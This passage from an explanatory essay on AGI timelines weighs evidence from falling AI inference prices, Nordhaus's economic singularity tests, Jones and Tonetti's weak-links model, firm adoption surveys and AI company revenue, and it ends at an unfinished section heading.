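| Gundlach and colleagues, science exam | 5.3-fold | 4.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 2.8 years |
| Roodman and Bye, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 2.7 years |

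Zhu's rate applies here only if the number of tokens per task stays the same. All of these waits also assume a constant rate, although Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows. If the quarterly decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, the $1,000 task costs around $4 by the end. A slowdown matters less than it might seem because most of the saving comes early.

These calculations help estimate when AGI would affect jobs. An AGI that initially cost $5,000 for work that a person does in an hour for $50 would become competitive in two years if its price fell tenfold each year, or in almost three if it fell fivefold. Some forecasters count AI as AGI only once it is cheaper than a human worker, so their date depends on the price trend. They still have to estimate separately when the expensive version will arrive.

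Falling prices could bring the first AGI forward if today's models could already do everything an AGI must do when given 1,000 times as much computation per task. If prices fell tenfold each year, that much computation would become affordable in three years. But many tasks are beyond a given model however long it runs. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation. If AGI needs more abilities of that kind, making existing models cheaper to run won't supply them.

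Enormous price falls have not been enough to produce AGI so far. If the cost of reaching a fixed score falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 370,000-fold in five years, though Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch AI measured AI prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

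### Could the cost of running the best models delay AGI?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks rising costs will slow AI progress. According to Epoch AI's summary, he argues that reinforcement learning mainly helps models make good use of longer answers. Customers pay for those longer answers every time they use the model, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning improves models little for the computation it uses. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation per question raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far on the scale Ord used. Reinforcement learning would therefore need 10,000 times as much computation (100 times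 100) to match the larger gain. If that is right, developers will soon have to rely on longer answers for further progress, and growth in computing will improve AI much less than it has so far.

Epoch AI replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' computing axes and that Ord had few points to estimate the slopes from. Better training methods can also improve the returns. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an older one, though at a far smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI also argues that the cost burden is temporary, because the price of a given ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. It adds that the decline may slow, since very small models may be unable to do complex work however well developers train them.

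This reply is stronger as an argument about when an AI ability becomes cheap to use than about when it first arrives. Ord is mainly concerned with how hard it is to reach the next ability, and a fall in price after a model reaches one ability doesn't make the next any easier to reach.

Whether the cost of new abilities is a serious obstacle depends on how it compares with human pay. Ord calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which were near the limit of its ability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more optimistic. It found from METR's data that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. On this view, AI runs have become more expensive because the tasks are longer, and automation should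 arrive about when METR's trend in time horizons implies.

The 3% figure covers only successful attempts. At a 50% success rate, a user needs two attempts on average, which brings the cost to about 6% if failures cost as much as successes, plus the cost of checking which attempt worked. AI is still far cheaper than a person for many tasks. But Gundlach and colleagues found rising costs on benchmarks whose questions stayed the same, so longer tasks can't explain that increase, and some of it is a higher price for better answers.

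High running costs wouldn't by themselves stop a company from building the first AGI. A laboratory that spent $3,000 running a model on one puzzle could afford to demonstrate an AGI that costs far more than a human worker. The cost of training is a more likely obstacle, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt tasks many times. A million attempts at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion. If better chips and algorithms cut costs tenfold in a year, the same training would cost $100 million a year later. An expensive stage of training might therefore delay AGI by a year or two, if developers already know what to train.

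## Does cheaper computing show up in the economy as it should if AGI were near?

The Stanford economist Chad Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computing is trillions of times cheaper than it was in the nineteenth century, but average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year. If machines were close to doing most cognitive work, one might expect signs of it in national statistics, such as faster productivity growth or a larger share of income going to the owners of machines.

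Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out the signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in American data. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. That isn't the same as AGI, but in his account growth accelerates because computers become able to replace human work, so people also cite his tests in debates about AGI timelines.

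### When cheap information transforms an economy

Nordhaus starts from the fact that an economy needs more than information. A bakery with free computing still needs flour, ovens and bakers. Whether cheap computing transforms growth therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information can replace other inputs.

As information gets cheaper, its share of consumer spending grows only if the elasticity of demand is above one, as with any other good. At an elasticity of 1.25, with computers getting 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods, their share rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade, which is almost exactly what happened after 2000. But across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share. Nordhaus estimates that this loss of share slowed the growth of total consumption by about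 0.1 percentage points a year. Even with elastic demand, consumption could never grow faster than output in the fastest-improving industry.

Runaway growth would have to come from production. In Nordhaus's model, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like) produce all output, and "labour" stands for every other input. Output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \alpha\,(g_A + g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

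where $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of capital and labour, $g_A$ is the rate at which capital gets more productive, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to capital. People save a fixed fraction of output and invest it in more capital.

If the elasticity is exactly one, $\alpha$ never changes. Capital eventually grows as fast as output, and the equation becomes

$$g_Y = g_L + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,g_A$$

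If information capital earns 5% of income and improves by 10% a year, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth indefinitely.

With an elasticity below one, $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero as information becomes abundant. Economic growth then falls to the growth rate of the labour force, so income per person stops rising, however good computers become.

With an elasticity above one, $\alpha$ rises towards one and labour hardly limits output any more. Growth then approaches

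$$g_Y = h + s\,c\,e^{ht} - \delta$$

where $h$ is the yearly improvement in capital, $s$ is the fraction of output saved, $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out and $c$ is a constant. The middle term grows exponentially, so the growth *rate* has no upper limit. Better machines produce more output, and part of that output pays for more machines, which are better still.

Nordhaus simulated this case with constant labour, capital productivity rising 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Runaway growth began after about 70 years. It took that long because the elasticity was only slightly above one. Each doubling of effective capital per worker therefore raised the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only 15%, so moving capital's share from 40% to 80% required about 13 doublings. By year 80, wages were growing 200% a year, even as labour's share of income headed towards zero.

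### Six tests

If the economy were on this path, several statistics should be moving in a particular direction. The table gives Nordhaus's results, based on American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Sign of a coming takeoff | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labour and capital | Elasticity above one | About one, too uncertain to call | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s, much slower since 1970 | Negative |
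| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital-output ratio | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Weakly positive |
| Mismeasurement | Hidden gains that speed up productivity in other industries | No general speed-up | Negative |

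The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure. Recent estimates that Nordhaus reviews range from 0.7 to 1.25. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if he assumes technology favours neither labour nor capital, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. For information-processing equipment alone, he gets 1.57 since 1929 but 0.71 since 2000.

Nordhaus used his simulation to estimate a takeoff date from the two positive tests. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. The model also concerns information capital, while the income statistic covers everything that isn't paid to employees,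 including mineral royalties and business owners' earnings, so its rise may have little to do with computers.

Nordhaus uses the mismeasurement test to answer Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus points out that businesses buy 77% of information technology. If better software lets an airline carry more passengers with the same planes and staff, the airline's measured productivity rises even if statisticians undervalue the software. He found no broad acceleration of this kind between 1987 and 2014. Consumer purchases, which are about 2.5% of GDP, could still hide some growth. Underestimating their improvement by 10% a year would hide 0.25 percentage points of growth. Nordhaus's draft gives 0.025 points, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The larger figure is not trivial, but it is far below the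 growth a takeoff would bring.

The version that Nordhaus published in 2021 is slightly more cautious. In its opening pages, which Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a way to get early warning. The list of tests also varies between versions. Futurism reported seven tests, two of them positive. A summary in the forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* includes wage growth, which should accelerate but was slowing, and the price of capital goods, which was falling only slowly outside computing.

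### The indicators up to 2026

Productivity growth has not taken off since. Total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew 0.8% a year from 1987 to 2024 and 0.9% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*. More recent figures in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, show growth of 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) mentions much recent discussion of a productivity revival. But Quartz (2026) reported that growth in output per hour for the first quarter of 2026 was revised down to an annual rate of only 0.3%, though a single quarter is too noisy to settle the matter.

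Capital's share of income has kept rising. Workers received 54.1% of nonfarm business output in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record and down from 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The remaining 45.9% is close to what Nordhaus projected. A straight line that rises at his pace and reaches 80% in 2100 passes through about 45% in 2026.

The capital-output ratio is harder to interpret. The Bureau measures the services that capital provides, while Nordhaus used the capital stock. On the Bureau's measure, the ratio rose 0.7% a year from 1990 to 2007, 0.3% from 2007 to 2019 and 0.1% from 2019 to 2024. FRED's series on capital productivity implies another 0.1% rise in 2025. The ratio has risen, as a takeoff requires, but its growth has slowed when it should be accelerating.

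The closest recent evidence on information capital is in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They find that the share of private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is a share of income, whereas Nordhaus used the share of the capital stock, and the data were published in 2024, too early to include most of the recent spending on AI data centres. Still, businesses bought far more computing while spending a smaller share of their income on it, as expected if the elasticity is below one.

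### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti explain the falling share by arguing that production is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. Making a product takes many different tasks, and a great deal of one can't make up for too little of another. In the simplest version, with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 between them, output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{Y_1} + \dfrac{1}{Y_2}}$$

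If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are both 2, output is 1. If a machine then does an infinite amount of the first task, output rises only to 2, because the second task limits it.

More generally, if the elasticity is $\sigma$ and tasks that account for a share $s$ of GDP become infinitely productive while nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive labour, which they estimate at a third of GDP. They prefer an elasticity of 0.3.

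| Tasks made infinitely productive | Gain in GDP, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | 19% | 50% | 238% |

They report the 19% as 18%. Either figure seems surprisingly small for unlimited thought, partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If all of them moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. That would still be a one-time rise in income, not runaway growth.

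Jones gives radiology as an example. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they are paid more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

The elasticity of 0.3 and Nordhaus's estimate of about one measure different things, so they need not conflict. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3 describes substitution between tasks, such as designing a phone and assembling it. Within a single task, their model treats machines and workers as perfect substitutes, so a firm switches to machines as soon as they are cheaper. These switches make capital and labour more substitutable in the economy as a whole than the tasks are with each other.

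According to their model, these switches also produced most past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at the tasks each performs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023.

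Those figures depend on how quickly firms automated tasks, which official statistics don't record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them were done by machines in each decade. For private business, its answers imply that the share done by machines rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If firms actually automated tasks half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

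Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research as well as production, so that new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones's slides from May 2026 raise the income gain in the slow scenario to 15% and the 2040 growth rate in the fast one to 13%. The fast scenario already looks too fast, because its growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, while business output grew 2.6% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

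### Does a calm economy mean AGI is far away?

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that the data reject the model, adding that the best estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital are below one. But he called it "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits better. Nordhaus mentions another way a singularity could happen, in which output spent on research yields more than proportional gains in knowledge and growth explodes whatever the elasticity. He sets it aside because productivity growth hasn't accelerated and research probably has diminishing returns.

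Jones and Tonetti's model partly meets Hanson's request. It fits the falling income share of computers, yet growth can still explode with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, because firms keep handing tasks over to machines until few or none are left for people. This undermines Nordhaus's first test, since an elasticity below one no longer rules out a takeoff. The model also undermines his third test, since capital's share of income can hold steady during a takeoff. In the model's central case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and capital's share stays around 36% while growth accelerates.

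A more basic objection is that the economy may change only after AGI exists. An elasticity estimated from past data reflects machines that could not do most cognitive work. Nordhaus's own aircraft example shows how abruptly this could change. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. Data from when planes still needed a pilot would not show when they could fly without one.

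Weak links strengthen this objection. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, even infinitely productive cognitive labour raises GDP by only 19%, or 48% if displaced workers find other work. Spread over ten years, that adds roughly 2 to 4 percentage points to annual growth. Growth in an economy with AGI could therefore stay far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. Many people use weak links to argue against dramatic forecasts about AI, but the same argument implies that slow growth is poor evidence that AGI is distant.

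In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey complains that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and that its components would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. The model's pace comes from the history of tractors, robots and office computers. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects bottlenecks to remain after 2030, but mostly in things like energy rather than human labour. On that view, growth could stay modest even if machines could do nearly all the work.

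One of several replies from economists is that some forecasts are about growth itself. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, has defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and gave it about an 80% chance by 2100, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Her definition is almost exactly Nordhaus's singularity, so his indicators are directly relevant to her forecast. Weak links are relevant too, because they could delay such growth for decades after AI becomes capable enough.

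Periods of fast or slow change also tend to persist. A participant in the forum thread argued that the past 40 years of relative stagnation should make us expect a takeoff at least 20 to 40 years later. Based on economic arguments alone, the participant would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still give a meaningful probability to a much earlier one.

The reply most relevant to AGI is that AI research has weak links too. In the abstract of "A.I. and Our Economic Future," Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If these decisions are hard to automate, AI will speed up its own development less than its coding skill suggests, and AGI forecasts that rely on this feedback loop should be later. AI research is too small a part of the economy for national statistics to measure this effect,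 so data on how much AI speeds up progress at AI companies would be a better test.

Finally, if AI replaces labour gradually, signs of it should appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus expects them to appear early enough for people to prepare, but the faster AI spreads, the less time people would have. Suppose AI systems earn 0.5% of national income and their share triples each year, entirely at labour's expense. In the first year, capital's share of income would rise by one percentage point. It has recently risen by about that much every two years, so economists could easily mistake the change for noise, yet three years later AI would earn about 40% of national income.

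## Do AI's uptake by firms and its revenue show how near AGI is?

If AI were close to doing most cognitive work, firms that pay for that work should be among the first to notice. Surveys of firms show moderate uptake and little effect so far on jobs or profits. Yet AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of almost any earlier business of their size. People who expect AGI soon tend to cite the revenue, while those who doubt it often cite the surveys.

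### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau publishes new figures on firms' use of AI every two weeks, from a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses. The series starts in autumn 2023, when 3.8% of firms used AI (U.S. Census Bureau, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, 2023). The survey then asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". EIG, an American research group, points out that this leaves out businesses that use AI only for marketing or tax records. By this narrow definition, 10% of firms used AI in September 2025.

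In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use in any business function, and the share reporting use was 17.3%. Most of the jump from the previous figure came from the new question. With the wording unchanged, the share rose to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The survey's wording has since changed again. President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the survey now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the old name (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys after the change put use at 24.2% and 25.0%, the second covering the two weeks to 1 November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether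 They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first of these surveys, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. Over the same period, the share using AI among firms that answered yes or no rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so uptake probably hasn't stopped growing.

A late-2025 report of a plateau was premature. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the Census data that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at firms with more than 250 employees. But Willison calculated that, under the broader question, use at the largest firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

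Surveys give very different estimates of AI adoption. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which implies that 78% of American workers are at firms that use AI. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of firms and the second is a share of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI more than small firms do, and they employ 56% of workers although they make up only 0.9% of American firms.

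Weighting by employment closes less than a quarter of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census Bureau's own survey, finds that it raises the 18% to only 32%. The rest must come from other differences, such as who answers and how much AI use they think is worth reporting. Allen suggests that firms may still take the Census question to mean substantial use.

Other surveys add to the range of estimates. TechRadar's *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth* covers a New York Fed survey of small firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of business owners who had attended the bank's training programme. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

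| Who is counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms using AI in any function | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers at firms using AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| US small firms in the New York Fed survey | 2026 | 46% |
| Owners who attended Goldman Sachs's programme | August 2026 | 86% |
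| Firms in OECD countries | 2025 | 20% |

Firms have recently predicted their own near-term uptake well. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which just over 20% of firms expected, in late 2025, to be using AI within six months. The actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21%. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, executives surveyed in seven countries in mid-2026 expected only a net 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years. Nobody knows yet whether firms can predict that far ahead.

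### Wide use, small effects

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few things. The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms about AI use in 15 business functions, from finance to customer service (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the firms using AI do so in three or fewer functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of owners used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations.

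Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three.

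By the October revision of the study, which covers almost 9,000 executives in seven countries, the share of firms using AI had risen to 78%. The executives still thought AI had added only about 0.2% a year to productivity, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026).

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found a similar gap at big companies. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

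Even in software, where AI is unusually capable, much of the gain does not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

AI can speed up coding a lot while increasing the number of software releases much less. Suppose AI lets programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, while planning, reviewing and testing take as long as before. If writing code used to take 36% of the work on a release, developers can finish about 30% more releases in the same time. The other 64% of the work hasn't sped up either because AI can't do it well enough or because companies haven't yet reorganised to let AI do it.

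### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly, mainly because people, companies and laws change slowly. If they are right, modest uptake is weak evidence about what AI can do.

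Their view has a well-known precedent in the history of electric power, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Managers had to arrange the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and the shafts had to keep turning even when only a few machines were working.

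Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery. Many owners who switched put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't much change how the work was done.

The big gains from electricity came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines on a single floor in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. This often took a new building and engineers who knew how to design it, and few owners would scrap a factory that still made money. According to 24 Chasa's summary of David, electricity did not raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s, about four decades after it first appeared.

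An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot today is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. To gain much more, the insurer might have to let AI settle routine claims from start to finish and keep people for disputes. The insurer would need to rewrite its software and procedures, and regulators might have to agree. Even if AI were already good enough, these changes could take years.

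By a rough comparison, AI is spreading faster than factory motors did. Motors went from under 5% of factory power in 1899 to about half by around 1920, a logistic growth rate $k$ of about 0.15 a year. In the Census figures, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in ten and a half months, a rate of about 0.5. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2028. The comparison is rough because a firm counts as a user even if one employee tried a chatbot once in the past two weeks, while the figures for motors measure the share of factory power they supplied.

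Some of the four-decade delay in the factory example was a wait for better technology, since motors improved and electricity became much cheaper over that period. The example therefore doesn't show that institutions would have taken forty years to adopt the motors and power supplies of 1920.

### Missing abilities

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that companies would quickly hire AI that could truly do a person's job, so he doesn't think institutions explain AI's limited earnings. Companies hire people all the time despite the considerable risk of not knowing how good a candidate is. An AI worker could read all of a company's files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already proved itself.

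AGI differs from the electric motor in how much workplaces must change to use it. Factories had to change because their layout suited steam engines. Offices already suit workers who read emails, join calls and ask colleagues for help, so an AI able to do all that could start in an existing job without any redesign. Firms need to make fewer changes as AI gets better at adapting to the workplace.

Patel adds that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. He thinks companies would spend trillions on AI if it could do these workers' jobs. Even by the highest reported figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $135 billion, which is less than half a percent of wages if those total $30 trillion. He concludes that today's models lack abilities human workers have, above all the ability to keep learning on the job.

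His argument is strong evidence that AGI isn't already on sale. Epoch AI's test of six models on its own staff's work, which none passed, also supports this conclusion. But his argument probably understates some barriers to adoption. If the law requires a doctor to sign prescriptions, a hospital can't let an AI do it, however well the AI would do the job. A company may also want someone it can hold responsible when a mistake costs millions.

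Patel's argument also concerns the present. A model that lacks one crucial ability might earn little today but a great deal a year later if researchers supply that ability. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, similarly argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it can't yet do, so forecasts based on its current uses will be far too low.

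Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, AI can affect about 20% of tasks, and automating them is worth the cost in 23% of cases, so AI automates 4.6% of all tasks. Total costs on those tasks fall by 15%, which raises their productivity by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a better version of today's language models, but not for the AI of ten years from now. He notes that a 2016 list of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

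### What would separate the two explanations

The clearest test would be how quickly companies bought an AI that had done a remote job for several months as well as a good employee, at a lower cost, in a trial where supervisors didn't know which workers were AI. Patel would be right if companies bought millions of copies within a year or two, while Narayanan and Kapoor would be right if most companies still didn't buy it, even where the law allowed it. Nobody can run this test until such an AI exists.

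In the meantime, new models offer a weaker test of what limits adoption. A company's procedures hardly change in the week a better model comes out, so if its use of AI rises sharply then, the old model's abilities were probably limiting that use.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports usage data from the company's business customers. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's most capable reasoning models and 1.4-fold overall. That period included two major releases after GPT-5.5. People in these firms evidently wanted better models and started using them within months.

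OpenAI also compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing, to check whether use grew most where models had improved most. Departments tended to shift more of their requests to the most capable models when GPT-5.6 did their typical tasks much better than GPT-5.5, but the correlation was only 0.34. Squaring it suggests that improvements in ability explain about 12% of the differences between departments. With only 19 departments, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about 15% of the time. The data also cover only firms that had already bought AI, so they can't show what is stopping the others.

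New firms offer another comparison because they have no old procedures to replace. If institutions are limiting what firms get from AI, a start-up should be able to use today's AI to do with ten people what an established competitor does with a hundred, but if AI's abilities are the limit, the start-up will soon have to hire too. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. According to Willison's figures, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees use AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. These differences fit the institutional explanation, but they concern only whether firms use AI at all. Data on output per worker at new firms would be much more informative.

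Both explanations may be right for different kinds of work. Programmers can use a new model the day it comes out, and when it fails, it's usually because the model wasn't good enough. Hospitals and courts might take years to adopt a model even if it is good enough.

### What AI companies earn

Surveys count a firm that spends $20 a month on AI the same as one that spends $20 million, but revenue reflects the difference. The main revenue figures are run rates, and they vary in reliability. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion.

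| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | $30 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | Early May 2026 | nearly $45 billion | Press report |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

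The last two OpenAI figures imply growth of about 75% in less than seven weeks. That would be extraordinarily fast even for an AI company, so the figures may measure different things, or one may be wrong.

Anthropic also grew exceptionally fast. Its revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, as a commenter called JoshYou noted under Schubert's essay on AI sceptics, a pace that would multiply revenue about 80-fold over a full year. Between late December and late March, the share of American firms using AI rose only from 17.7% to 19.1%. Some of Anthropic's new revenue may have come from competitors' customers or from other countries, but much of it probably came from firms that already used AI and began using far more. Use of AI can therefore increase rapidly even when the adoption rate is modest.

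### Revenue as evidence against long timelines

Schubert considers revenue the least theory-laden and arguably the most direct evidence against very long timelines. Bio Anchors relied on a doubtful comparison between brains and computers, and METR's time horizons depend on test tasks that may not resemble real work. Revenue avoids both problems because it measures what customers pay. He thinks plausible projections of revenue growth have AI making up a large part of economic activity in less than ten years.

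He also argues against dismissing the growth as hype. Investors may well be wrong about what an AI company will be worth in ten years, but customers use the product every day, and he thinks a cautious person shouldn't assume they are mistaken about its value.

Revenue is better evidence of AI's usefulness when it comes from some customers than from others. A law firm that renews its subscription every year presumably finds it useful. A start-up living on investors' money can buy AI for years without earning back the cost, so part of the revenue could depend on a bubble. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI but can't yet point to any productivity gain.

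Yarrow Bouchard, who called extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism", replied that the revenue fits several explanations, including an investment bubble and narrow AI that is very useful but won't lead to AGI soon. Bouchard also objected that fast growth over a few years can make any company seem destined to take over the world economy. Nobody takes the growth of Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain, as a sign that it will invent AGI, yet at its rate of about 15% a year, its sales would pass the present size of the American economy in a little over sixty years.

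The sandwich chain shows that extrapolation alone isn't evidence, but it is not a close parallel to AI companies. The chain can sell more sandwiches without changing its product, whereas AI companies probably can't keep multiplying their revenue unless their models take on more of the work people do. The higher the revenue rises, the harder it gets to explain with narrow products. Programming tools and chatbots could plausibly account for all of $50 billion a year, but not $10 trillion.

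Revenue can also be one input among several, so that no particular sales figure has to stand for AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that regularly updates its published AGI timelines, uses revenue this way, alongside measures of ability such as time horizons. Suppose a forecaster had estimated in 2024 that AI companies would earn about $100 billion a year by late 2026 if AGI were coming around 2030, and about $30 billion if it were coming around 2045. The actual figures favour the earlier date. How much she should change her forecast depends on how closely revenue was tied to ability in her two scenarios, because a price war or a popular new product could also have changed revenue.

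### Where the curve leads

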